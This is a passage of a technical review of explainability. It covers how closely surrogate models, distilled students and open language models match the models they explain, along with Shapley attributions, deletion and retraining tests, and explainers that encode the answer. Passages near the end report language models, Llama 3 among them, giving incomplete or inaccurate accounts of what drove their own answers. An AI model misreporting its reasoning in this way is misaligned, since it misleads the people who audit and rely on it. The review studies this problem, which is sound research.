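reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those cases. It stops splitting a node once the network almost certainly gives every case there the same output. Craven and Shavlik also limited each tree to 15 internal nodes, to keep it readable.

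Because TREPAN draws each feature separately, the cases it invents lack the correlations found in real data. In the hospital example, it would generate young patients with many earlier admissions and old patients with none, and the forest's outputs for them would help show whether the forest relies on age or on earlier admissions. But Craven and Shavlik measured agreement on ordinary test cases, which keep these correlations, so a tree that had picked the wrong feature could still score well.

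| Task | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary tree | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network | Share of the network's errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |

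We can calculate the last column from the others because each task has two classes. If the network's error rate is e and the tree's is f, the fraction of cases that both get wrong is (agreement + e + f − 1) / 2. Dividing this by e gives the share of the network's errors that the tree reproduces.

The heart disease and promoter trees are each about three percentage points less accurate than their networks, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either tree as a description of its network. But the heart disease tree reproduces 90% of its network's errors, while the promoter tree reproduces only 40%. The promoter tree is also right more often than it agrees with its network.

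TREPAN's trees were more accurate than ordinary trees on all four tasks, and significantly so on three. That supports using them in place of the network, the purpose Zhou called rule extraction *using* networks. To judge them as descriptions of the network, we would want to know how often an ordinary tree, fitted only to true labels, agrees with the network. Craven and Shavlik did not report this, but for heart disease the accuracies limit how high that agreement could be. A tree with 71.0% accuracy can agree with a network with 84.5% accuracy on at most 86.5% of cases, so TREPAN's 94.1% agreement must reflect something it learned from the network. On the other three tasks, the accuracies do not rule out that an ordinary tree agrees with the network as often as TREPAN's does.

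### Networks trained to copy other networks

In knowledge distillation, one network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). Engineers mostly use it to make large models smaller. The student is a surrogate too complex for people to follow, so distillation shows how closely a surrogate can match a model when it does not have to be interpretable.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured accuracy and agreement separately in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* They trained student models on the outputs of teacher models, without true labels. Their easiest task was recognising handwritten digits with LeNet-5, a small network. They trained the teacher on just 200 images, which left it 84% to 86% accurate. With the full training set, it would have been over 99% accurate, leaving very few errors to copy. A student of the same design, trained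 on the weak teacher's outputs for several hundred thousand images, agreed with it on over 99% of test images, so the student must have reproduced more than nine in ten of the teacher's errors.

The result was very different on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The teacher and student were both ResNet-56, a much larger network. Stanton and colleagues enlarged the student's training set with up to 50,000 computer-generated images. The student's agreement with the teacher on test images rose as they added images but stayed below 80%, while its accuracy fell.

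Accuracy fell because the student was initially more accurate than its teacher, so it had to lose accuracy as it approached a perfect match. A student that starts out less accurate than its teacher has to gain accuracy to match it. When Stanton and colleagues used a more accurate teacher, which averaged the outputs of three networks, the student's accuracy and agreement both rose. Whether the two scores move together therefore depends partly on which network is more accurate at the start.

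In another experiment they split the CIFAR-100 training images into halves and trained teachers on one half. Some students then learned from the teachers' outputs on that same half, and others from the teachers' outputs on the other half. The first group was more accurate on test images but agreed less with the teachers, so choosing students by accuracy would have selected the worse copies.

A student with the same design as its teacher could match it perfectly by having the same weights, so its failure to do so is surprising. Stanton and colleagues traced the failure mainly to the training procedure. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-20 student matched its teacher on only 79% of the images it had trained on, and 83% after more than sixteen times as much training. Agreement came close to 100% only when the student started from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones, with at least 37.5%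 from the teacher. These students had the right design and unlimited access to the teacher's outputs, so we should not expect a small readable tree to match a large image classifier closely.

### An independent teacher as a discriminant test

Stanton and colleagues also warn that accuracy alone can produce agreement. Networks with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of cases, even if neither has copied the other.

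Their remedy was to train another student in exactly the same way from an independent teacher. If M is the original teacher, S its student and S′ the student of the independent teacher, the relevant quantity is

agreement of S with M − agreement of S′ with M

This is a discriminant test like the one described earlier, except that it compares two surrogates with one model rather than one surrogate with two models. Its advantage is that S and S′ learn by the same procedure, so they should be about equally accurate. Any agreement that comes from the data, the difficulty of particular images or the network design should benefit both students, so subtracting one student's agreement from the other's removes it.

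Stanton and colleagues ran this control on CIFAR-100 with teachers that averaged up to five networks. The best student of the largest teacher reached 86% agreement with it. But students of an independent teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did, so most of that agreement reflects what competent networks on this task have in common. Averaging several networks probably makes the test harder to pass, because it removes some of the peculiarities that a student could copy.

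### Language models and small datasets

In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) studied language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 tasks. Distillation improved the average performance of the smaller students by up to 10%. They calculated rank correlations between student performance (apparently the gain from distillation) and how often the student gave the teacher's answer. All six correlations on mathematics tests were negative, from −0.09 to −0.63, although only two were statistically significant. On eight tests of common sense they ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and none was significant.

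These correlations show that a student's improvement from distillation is not evidence that it copies its teacher more closely. Accuracy and agreement could still be related, because a student that already performs well has little to gain from distillation, however often it agrees with its teacher.

Ramesh and colleagues also used BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording, to compare the reasoning that students and teachers wrote before answering. On the mathematics tests, the correlations between BLEU and student performance ranged from −0.25 to 0.01, and none was significant. A second measure, based on similarity of meaning, gave nearly the same ranking as BLEU. But both measures compare only the written text, and two models can write similar reasoning while their answers depend on different parts of the question.

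In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy and agreement were much more closely related when students had less data than their teachers. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images, a student trained on true labels was 35% accurate, and one trained on the teacher's outputs was about 61% accurate. With all the images, distillation added only two percentage points to an accuracy of 74%. Across datasets and sample sizes, the gain in accuracy correlated strongly with the gain in agreement. They present this as a revision of Stanton and colleagues' conclusions, although their own students never reached full agreement either.

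The two sets of results are compatible because students trained on little data are far less accurate than their teachers, so they must become more accurate to match them. Lanzillotta and colleagues measured the gain in agreement against a student that had learned from true labels. With a tenth of the data, that student was so inaccurate that it could agree with a teacher of about 74% accuracy on at most 61% of images. Much of the gain in agreement may therefore reflect higher accuracy. Comparing against a student trained on equally little data by an independent teacher would show how much.

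### Close copies that predict the data poorly

Agreement with a model does not support claims about the task itself, because a surrogate can match its model closely and still predict the truth poorly. In Eshbaugh's insurance example, the surrogate scored 0.92 against the network but 0.67 against true costs. The network scored 0.87 against true costs, and a linear model fitted directly to those costs scored 0.78.

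The gap could be even larger despite high agreement. The surrogate's typical error against the true costs can be as large as its typical error against the network plus the network's typical error against the costs. If the network's outputs vary about as much as the costs do, scores of 0.92 and 0.87 correspond to errors of 0.28 and 0.36 standard deviations. The surrogate's error against the true costs could then be between 0.08 and 0.64 standard deviations, which corresponds to a score between about 0.59 and 0.99.

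The exact size of Eshbaugh's gap should be read with some caution, however, because part of it may come from how the data were split or how the models were fitted. If a network's errors have no linear relation to its inputs, the best linear surrogate for the network is also the best linear model of the data, and both should score 0.78 here. The surrogate's score of 0.67 implies that the network makes systematic errors that a linear correction could remove. By these figures, the correction would raise the network's score from 0.87 to about 0.98, which seems unlikely for such a simple change.

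Agreement can also vary between groups. Eshbaugh's surrogate for house prices captured about 65% of the variation in the network's outputs in middle-income and rich districts, but only 29% in the poorest tenth. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fitted decision trees and additive models to black-box classifiers and compared agreement across groups of people. Agreement differed between groups by zero to 13.5 percentage points, and the group with the lowest agreement was not always the minority. In the hospital example, a tree with 95% agreement overall could still be a poor guide to the forest's predictions for one group of patients.

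### Comparing the reasons behind equal outputs

None of these scores shows whether a surrogate and its model depend on the same features. Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Moral (2023), in *Beyond Prediction Similarity*, proposed ShapGAP to test this. It uses SHAP, an attribution method that divides a prediction among the input features. Each feature's share is how much it changes the output, averaged over the orders in which the features could be added. ShapGAP computes these attributions for both the surrogate and the model on the same cases, then measures the distance between them. Slides from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, BSC (2023), list two options for this measurement, the straight-line distance and the cosine distance, which considers only the relative sizes of the attributions.

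Suppose the forest and the tree both add 0.3 to a patient's estimated risk, the forest because the patient has had four earlier admissions and the tree because the patient is 80. Their outputs are identical, so agreement is perfect for this patient. But the forest's attributions are 0.3 for admissions and 0 for age, and the tree's are the reverse. The straight-line distance between the two sets of attributions is 0.42, and the cosine distance is 1, the value for attributions with no features in common.

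ShapGAP is only as reliable as SHAP, which Mariotti and colleagues use as a stand-in for how each model works. If SHAP misdescribes both models in the same way, the distance between them will be small even if they work differently. Campbell and Fiske found the same problem with psychological measures. Some versions of SHAP also assign importance to features a model never uses if they correlate with features it does use. With those versions, the tree and the forest might look alike even if they use different features.

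### Can an open language model explain a closed one?

Chlenski and colleagues avoided a separate attribution method by deleting sentences and observing the effect. For each yes-or-no question they calculated a model's preference, and then the effect of each sentence on it:

preference = log P(yes) − log P(no)

effect of a sentence = preference with the full prompt − preference without the sentence

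Output agreement is the squared correlation between two models' preferences, and attribution agreement is the squared correlation between their sentence effects. Chlenski and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that output agreement "substantially overstates" agreement in behaviour. Their revised paper qualifies this by also reporting the medians for subsets of the questions.

| Questions included | Median output agreement | Median attribution agreement |
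|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| True answer is yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| True answer is no | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| True answer is yes, both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| True answer is no, both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Separating the questions by their true answer lowers output agreement because it removes the agreement that comes from both models usually being right. Sentence effects do not change in the same way, because each one compares a model with itself on the same question.

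The last two rows exaggerate the reversal because they include only questions that both models answered correctly. This restriction excludes every preference on the wrong side of zero, and correlations usually shrink when the range of the data narrows. Chlenski and colleagues therefore present these rows only as a diagnostic.

Attribution agreement is more stable, with medians between 0.43 and 0.56 in every row. It fell to 0.18 when Chlenski and colleagues shuffled the sentence effects, and was at least 0.91 when they repeated the measurements on the same models. An agreement of 0.45 is therefore well above chance but well below the limit set by measurement noise. When they paired a model they ran themselves with one they could reach only through a provider's interface, the highest value was 0.56, so even the best open surrogate left almost half of the variation in the other model's sentence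 effects unexplained. Deleting single words instead of sentences reduced the overall median to 0.17.

### Internal signals that look alike in every model

People who study an open model in place of a closed one often want to examine its internal workings. Chlenski and colleagues therefore also compared internal signals, including attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier part of the text. Average attention to each sentence was very similar across the open models, with a median squared correlation of 0.90. Even the smallest model, whose answers were unlike the others', had a similar pattern. But one model's attention had a median squared correlation of only 0.002 with another model's sentence effects.

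In Campbell and Fiske's terms, attention lacks discriminant validity here, because attention weights are nearly the same for models that behave differently. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to attention, because sentence effects, as Chlenski and colleagues define them, can be positive or negative, while attention weights are never negative. Attention could therefore identify the sentences that matter and still correlate poorly with their effects.

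Another of their analyses shows where the models diverge. Deleting a sentence shifts the model's final internal representation, which is a long list of numbers. The effect on the answer depends on the size of the shift and on how far it points along the direction that separates yes from no:

effect of a sentence = size of shift × length of yes–no direction × cosine of the angle between them

The models largely agreed on the size of the shift, with a median squared correlation of 0.84, but much less on the cosine, at 0.20. So the same deletions tend to change the models' answers strongly, but in different directions. Chlenski and colleagues call the pattern an access-validity inversion, because signals that require access to a model's internals reveal less about its sentence effects than deletions, which don't require that access. The pattern was weaker when they left out the instructions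 and considered only sentences in the passage. The size of one model's shift then explained 43% of the variation in the size of another model's sentence effects, up from 11%.

An open model can still be a useful guide on some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to identify the sentence in the passage that most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of questions where a single sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time. Choosing at random would have been right 29% of the time, and choosing by word overlap 63%. On the other questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. The word-overlap rule uses no information about GPT-4o, so only the 19 percentage points between 63% and 82% are evidence that the two models have something more specific in common.

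### Surrogates for choices without a right answer

Shared accuracy cannot inflate agreement if a task has no right answers. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* comes close to this situation. Language models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each described by four attributes rated low, medium or high. Neither option was better on everything, and the goals were deliberately vague. The surrogate was an additive formula,

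log-odds of choosing A = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

where each d is the difference between A and B on one attribute and each b is a weight fitted to the model's earlier choices. The attribute whose product b × d most favours the chosen option counts as the driver of the choice.

The formula predicted 80.4% of new choices, but when the models were asked for the most important attribute, they named the one with the largest contribution in the formula only 61.0% of the time. In the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest, the models named a different attribute 42% of the time, compared with 11% where they were furthest apart.

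Agreement of 80.4% does not show that the surrogate identified the attribute that drove the choice, since a formula that weighted all four attributes equally was only about 11% less accurate. An intervention on 314 cases in which the surrogate and the language model identified different attributes provides better evidence. Removing the surrogate's attribute from the description changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the attribute the model had named changed it in 36.0%. Setting the attribute to medium for both options gave similar results, at 59.6% and 30.6%. The surrogate was therefore usually a better guide than the model's own report, although in about two fifths of these cases the choice stayed the same when the surrogate's attribute was removed.

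### Cheap models that explain expensive ones

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for surrogate language models. Attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME may need 1,000 altered versions of an input to explain one output, so explaining 50 outputs of GPT-4o would cost over $100. Liu and colleagues generate the explanation from a cheap model instead, but only after two checks.

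They run one check once per task. For a sample of up to 50 inputs, they explain both models and measure how well each explanation predicts the expensive model's outputs on altered inputs. Write q_cheap for the score of the explanation taken from the cheap model and q_direct for the score of the explanation taken from the expensive model itself. For each input they calculate

d = q_cheap − 0.9 × q_direct

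and approve the cheap model for the task if a 95% confidence interval for the average of d lies entirely above zero. The other check applies to every input. If the two models give different outputs, Liu and colleagues discard the cheap explanation and pay for a direct one.

For GPT-4o, this procedure cut the cost by 90.5%, and explanations from the cheap models were over 90% as good as direct ones. The task-level check was right 98.9% of the time when it approved a cheap model.

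This does not necessarily conflict with the modest attribution agreement that Chlenski and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Chlenski and colleagues compared the exact effect of every deletion, while Liu and colleagues tested only whether an explanation predicts the model's outputs on altered inputs, a test that many different attributions can pass. Liu and colleagues also compared the models only on inputs where the models' outputs matched, and Chlenski and colleagues found that attribution agreement was highest when both models were right.

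Their figures also allow a discriminant test, which compares how well explanations of one model predict that model's outputs and another's. On a sentiment task, explanations of GPT-4o predicted GPT-4o's outputs with 91.7% accuracy and Qwen 2.5 7B's outputs with 89.0%, a difference of 2.7 percentage points. On multiple-choice exam questions, the figures were 88.0% and 79.3%, a difference of 8.7 points. The sentiment explanations transfer well largely because they contain little specific to either model. A threshold of 90% of the direct score does not correct for this. If most alterations leave the output unchanged, an explanation that always predicts the original output could also pass.

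Liu and colleagues also showed that explanations from surrogate models are useful in practice. They added misleading examples to GPT-4o's prompts until its accuracy fell below 80%, then removed the examples that the explanations marked as harmful. On the sentiment task, accuracy recovered to 94.0% with surrogate explanations and 94.2% with direct ones, compared with 87.1% after random deletions. For someone who only wants a better prompt, the surrogate explanation is as good as the direct one. But a misleading example is likely to harm any competent model, so this result is weak evidence that the surrogate explanation describes GPT-4o in particular.

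The check on each input matters most for safety. When an expensive model makes an unusual error, a cheap model often gives a different answer, so the procedure has to explain the expensive model directly, at full cost. An auditor who wants to understand those errors would therefore save much less than 90.5%. If both models make the same error, however, the input passes the check, and the auditor gets an explanation from the cheap model that may give the wrong reason for the expensive model's error.

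## Feature attributions scored by predictive performance

Researchers often score a feature attribution by using it to choose which features to delete or keep, then measuring how well a model predicts from the remaining ones. They usually compare those predictions with the true labels, so the score can depend on which features predict the labels in the data as well as on which features the explained model uses. The definition of the Shapley value, one of the most popular kinds of attribution, has the same ambiguity.

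### Shapley values and absent features

In game theory, the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, the attribution method behind ShapGAP, estimates Shapley values with the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. With M features, feature i receives

φᵢ = (1/M!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all M! orders in which the features could arrive one at a time, S is the set of features that arrive before i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are available.

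Most models cannot run with inputs missing, and the formula does not specify how to fill in absent features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two methods. The observational method uses values that usually accompany the known ones, while the interventional method chooses values without regard to the known ones, which breaks any correlation between the known and absent features.

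Take a model that simply returns x₁ and ignores a second feature, x₂. Both features follow a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1), their correlation is 0.8, and both equal 1 in the case to be explained. The two methods then give these expected outputs:

| Features available | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.8 |
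| Both | 1 | 1 |

They differ only in the third row. Under the observational method, an x₂ of 1 makes a high x₁ likely, so the expected output is 0.8. There are two orders of arrival, and the credit is the average over both:

- Interventional: x₁ gets (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and x₂ gets (0 + 0)/2 = 0.
- Observational: x₁ gets (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, and x₂ gets (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4.

The observational method therefore gives 40% of the credit to a feature the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, treat this as a failure. They require any attribution to satisfy the Dummy axiom, which gives a score of zero to any feature that cannot change the output. They fitted a sparse linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but the observational method gave non-zero scores to the other seven.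 An auditor who saw such a score for a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude that the model used it.

The interventional method also has a weakness. Because it ignores correlations between features, it runs the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a young child with an old person's medical history. The model's outputs for such cases may be erratic, yet they affect the attribution.

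### When each answer is the one wanted

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of method depends on whether someone wants to understand the model or the world. They recommend the interventional method for explaining a refused loan, because the applicant needs to know what the bank's model responds to. To test this, they trained a logistic regression on a large set of loans and ranked each applicant's features by both methods. They then set the features to their average values one by one, in order of rank. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

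That result is close to a mathematical certainty. For a linear model, the interventional score of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is its weight and μᵢ its average. This is exactly how much the output falls when the feature moves to its average, so no other ranking could have beaten it. The experiment still shows clearly what the interventional score means.

A biologist looking for genes that influence a drug's effect has little interest in any particular model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the others. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also credited genes the model had dropped. Giving zero to every gene the model doesn't use would be a drawback for this purpose.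 Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, likewise accept both the model and structures in the data as legitimate things to explain.

The distinction also clarifies the dispute over COMPAS. An observational attribution could attribute part of a risk score to race even if the program never receives race as an input. Chen and colleagues consider this useful because a model may rely on permitted features as proxies for a forbidden one. But such an attribution shows that scores vary with race among real people, whereas Rudin's objection to ProPublica concerned what the program calculates.

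Observational attributions are also limited as explanations of a model because they depend only on its outputs for cases that actually occur. If the hospital's forest relies on earlier admissions, and a tree that relies on age gives the same output for every realistic patient, the two models have identical observational attributions. These attributions therefore miss the difference between the models, as agreement does. Interventional attributions can reveal it because they include outputs for unusual combinations of age and admissions.

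### Deletion tests

Whichever method produces an attribution, a deletion test is the most common way to check it. The evaluator

1. ranks the features of each case by their attribution scores,
2. replaces the highest-ranked ones with an uninformative value, such as the average or a black pixel,
3. runs the model on the altered case, and
4. measures how much the output or the accuracy has changed.

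If the attribution has found the features that matter, deleting the highest-ranked ones should change the model's predictions more than deleting the same number at random. Evaluators usually repeat the test, deleting more features each time. They can also delete the lowest-ranked features and look for a small change, though *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of explanation methods, notes that the two deletion orders often produce different rankings of attribution methods.

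The criterion in step 4 matters a great deal. One widely used score, as Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, define it, is

score = accuracy on the original cases − accuracy on the altered cases

with both accuracies measured against the true labels. Suppose the hospital's forest is right on 900 of 1,000 patients, and an attribution identifies the basis of its output so well that deleting the top features reverses the output for every patient. The 900 correct outputs become wrong and the 100 wrong ones become right, so accuracy falls from 90% to 10% and the score is 0.8. Now suppose a worse attribution succeeds on the 900 patients but picks irrelevant features for the 100 the forest misjudges. Deletion leaves those 100 outputs unchanged and still wrong, accuracy falls to zero, and the score is 0.9.

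The label-based score is therefore higher for the attribution that explains none of the forest's errors. Counting how often deletion changes the forest's own output fixes this. By that measure, the better attribution scores 1.0 and the worse one 0.9.

Deletion also creates inputs unlike any the model has seen, and changing the criterion does not solve this problem. A photograph full of grey or black holes may confuse a network whichever pixels are missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effect on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images altered in the same way was 63.53% accurate. Most of the information needed to classify the images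 was still there, so the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed to remove this effect by retraining. Their procedure, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the attribution is good, the new network should be much less accurate. They trained five networks for each setting and compared the results with two controls that do not depend on the model, random deletion and a simple edge detector.

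They first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. They gave it the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the informative features, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

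On three collections of photographs, three popular attribution methods did no better than random deletion. One was integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel as a blank image gradually turns into the real one. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine attributions from several noisy copies of each image, did far better than random deletion.

Many researchers have since adopted ROAR. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics of these methods, calls it one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that deleting the half of the pixels its method ranked most important cut a retrained network's accuracy to about 30%, lower than with rival methods, and concludes that its method best identifies the features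 essential to the model's decisions. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tables of income and credit data, treating a faster loss of accuracy as a sign of a more faithful ranking.

### The original model's basis or the data's information?

ROAR measures what a different network can learn from altered data, not how the explained model responds when features are deleted, which is a problem for these conclusions. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the deleted features were very likely informative to the original model too.

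The two-feature example shows how that inference can fail. Suppose the model still returns x₁, but the true outcome equals x₂. The correct attribution gives all the credit to x₁. If an evaluator deletes x₁ and retrains, the new model uses x₂ and predicts perfectly, so x₁ seems unimportant. If the evaluator deletes x₂ instead, the new model can capture only 64% (0.8 squared) of the variation in the outcome. ROAR would therefore rank x₂ as the important feature, although the explained model never uses it.

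Hooker and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem. They advise evaluators to mask, before retraining, any features that the original model is known to ignore. This works for a sparse linear model, whose zero weights show which features it ignores. No one has a list of the features a deep network ignores, and attributions are partly meant to provide one.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, describe the same gap between what a model has learned and the information in the data. In their view, ROAR tests whether an attribution has found every feature relevant to the task, when a model may have learned to use only some of them. They also found that ROAR leaves pixels with negative attributions in place, because these pixels count against the chosen class and so rank last. Such pixels often belong to the object in the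 picture, perhaps because a different class shares them, and the retrained network can learn to recognise the object from them.

When Cai and colleagues ranked pixels by the absolute value of their scores, deleting the top 90% according to integrated gradients reduced accuracy to 6% below that of random deletion. Hooker and colleagues had already noticed that squaring the scores, which also removes the sign, made the basic methods perform slightly better than random. Some of the poor results for these methods therefore came from how ROAR treats negative scores.

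Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features and delete the rest. They also retrain only the network's last layer, which leaves most of the explained model unchanged and makes the test about 100 times faster than full retraining. However, the score is still accuracy against the true labels, and Hooker and colleagues had found that keeping features and retraining barely separated good attribution methods from bad ones.

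A ROAR score can also improve when an attribution loses information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps without using the model or the image, so the blurring could not add information about the model. Yet in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image collections, blurring lowered the retrained network's average accuracy, which counts as a better score. Another filter with a similar effect lowered it in 74. Some of the differences were small.

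The reason seems to be the shape of the deleted area. Scattered holes leave enough neighbouring pixels to reconstruct a picture, while one large hole can hide a whole object. On photographs of birds, deleting half the pixels at random left a retrained network 71% accurate, but deleting a randomly placed rectangle of the same area left it only 28% accurate. Neither deletion used any information about a model. Hooker and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad remove whole objects, which may explain part of these methods' success.

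The shape of the deleted area can also mislead in the other direction. If an attribution outlines a bird accurately, deleting that area leaves a bird-shaped hole, which a retrained network can learn to classify. Zheng and colleagues therefore adapt the model using random deletions that do not depend on any attribution, so it cannot learn to classify the holes left by a particular method. They also limit the deletions in the test to the amounts used during adaptation. The adapted model still differs from the explained model, but much less than a network trained from scratch does.

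*Unifying VXAI* points out that retraining tests also do not directly assess the original explanation of a given instance. The hospital might learn from ROAR that one attribution method tends to find informative measurements, but a clinician who doubts the forest's prediction for a single patient needs to know whether the attribution for that patient is right.

### Explainers that encode the answer

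Several methods train two networks to produce attributions that score well on predictive performance. A selector takes the whole input and chooses a few features, and a predictor is trained to give the right answer from those features alone. Because the two networks are trained together, the selector can learn to encode the answer in its choice of features, and the predictor can learn to decode it.

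In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) tested L2X, a method of this kind, on images of handwritten digits. L2X selected a single pixel per image, and its predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel cannot show which digit someone wrote. The selector had classified the digit and encoded it in the position of the chosen pixel, with 784 positions available to encode ten digits. Jethani and colleagues proved that one selected feature per case is enough for such a code whenever the input fully determines the answer and there are at least as many features as possible answers.

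EVAL-X is a proposed test that prevents an explanation from scoring well by encoding the answer in its choice of features. It trains a separate predictor on randomly chosen subsets of features, so the choice of features carries no information about the answer during training. The predictor then has to rely on the values of the features an explanation selects.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
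|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy falls almost to the 10% expected from guessing. To fix this, Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X, which trains the selector against a predictor that learns from random subsets, so a private code brings no benefit. Comparing REAL-X with BASE-X, which uses the same training technique without this change, suggests that the separate predictor accounts for the improvement.

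The problem also occurred with medical images. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's own predictor was 75.0% accurate, but EVAL-X was only 54.0% accurate using L2X's selections. Two radiologists judged whether the selected regions of 50 X-rays were sufficient for a diagnosis, and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 out of 4. This shows that the regions made medical sense, but not that any particular classifier relied on them.

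An explanation can encode the answer in less obvious ways than through a pixel's position. Suppose a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's survival. An explainer can use the blood test to choose the image, then leave the test out of the explanation. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding in a way that covers both kinds of case. An explanation encodes if knowing which features the explainer selected helps to predict the answer even after we know those features' values.

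One of their examples uses three fair coins, a, b and c. When c is 1, the label matches a with probability 0.9, and when c is 0, it matches b with probability 0.9. An explainer selects a when c is 1 and b otherwise, and never shows c. Someone who knows this rule can predict the label with 90% accuracy. But someone who knows only the value of a can predict it with 70% accuracy, because a matches the label 90% of the time when c is 1 and 50% of the time when c is 0. The other 20 percentage points come from the choice of feature.

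Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR gives this explanation its best possible score, because the two coins left after removing the selected one carry no information about the label. EVAL-X is better because no encoding explanation can reach its highest score, but it can still rank an encoding explanation above a less informative one that does not encode. Their own measure, STRIPE-X, starts with the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty proportional to how much the choice of features reveals about the label beyond what their values reveal.

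They compared the three tests on images made up of two coloured squares and two photographs of cats or dogs. The colour determined which photograph supplied the label. Higher scores are better in every column, and a score of −0.69 on EVAL-X or STRIPE-X corresponds to guessing.

| Explanation | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the colour and the relevant photograph | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
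| Always shows the same photograph | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Shows the relevant photograph but hides the colour | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

REAL-X failed this stricter test. When Puli and colleagues limited it to selecting one of the four parts of each image, it selected the relevant photograph and left out the colour every time. Its separate predictor prevents the selector from using an irrelevant pixel as a code for the answer, but the selector can still leave out what determined its choice.

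The language model Llama 3 behaved similarly. Puli and colleagues gave it short reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film, some ending with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and for all the words it had based its selection on. In over 70% of cases, it gave the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. A reader would wrongly conclude that only the adjective mattered.

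STRIPE-X depends on estimated probabilities, so poor estimates can produce misleading scores. Puli and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies whether the explanation concerns the data or a model. To score an explanation of a model, the evaluator has to use the model's outputs in place of the true labels.

### Scoring against human annotations

Another way to score an attribution is to compare it with features that people have marked as important. A radiologist might outline a tumour, and the evaluator would measure how much the highest-ranked pixels overlap with the outline. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that introduced new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used this kind of comparison, more than used any other criterion.

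An annotation records what a person would rely on rather than what the model uses, so comparing an attribution with it resembles scoring a surrogate against the true label rather than the model's output. An accurate heat map can score poorly, as with the classifier imagined by Lago and colleagues that reads the background of a scan. A method that always highlighted tumours would get a perfect score for any classifier, including one that ignored them.

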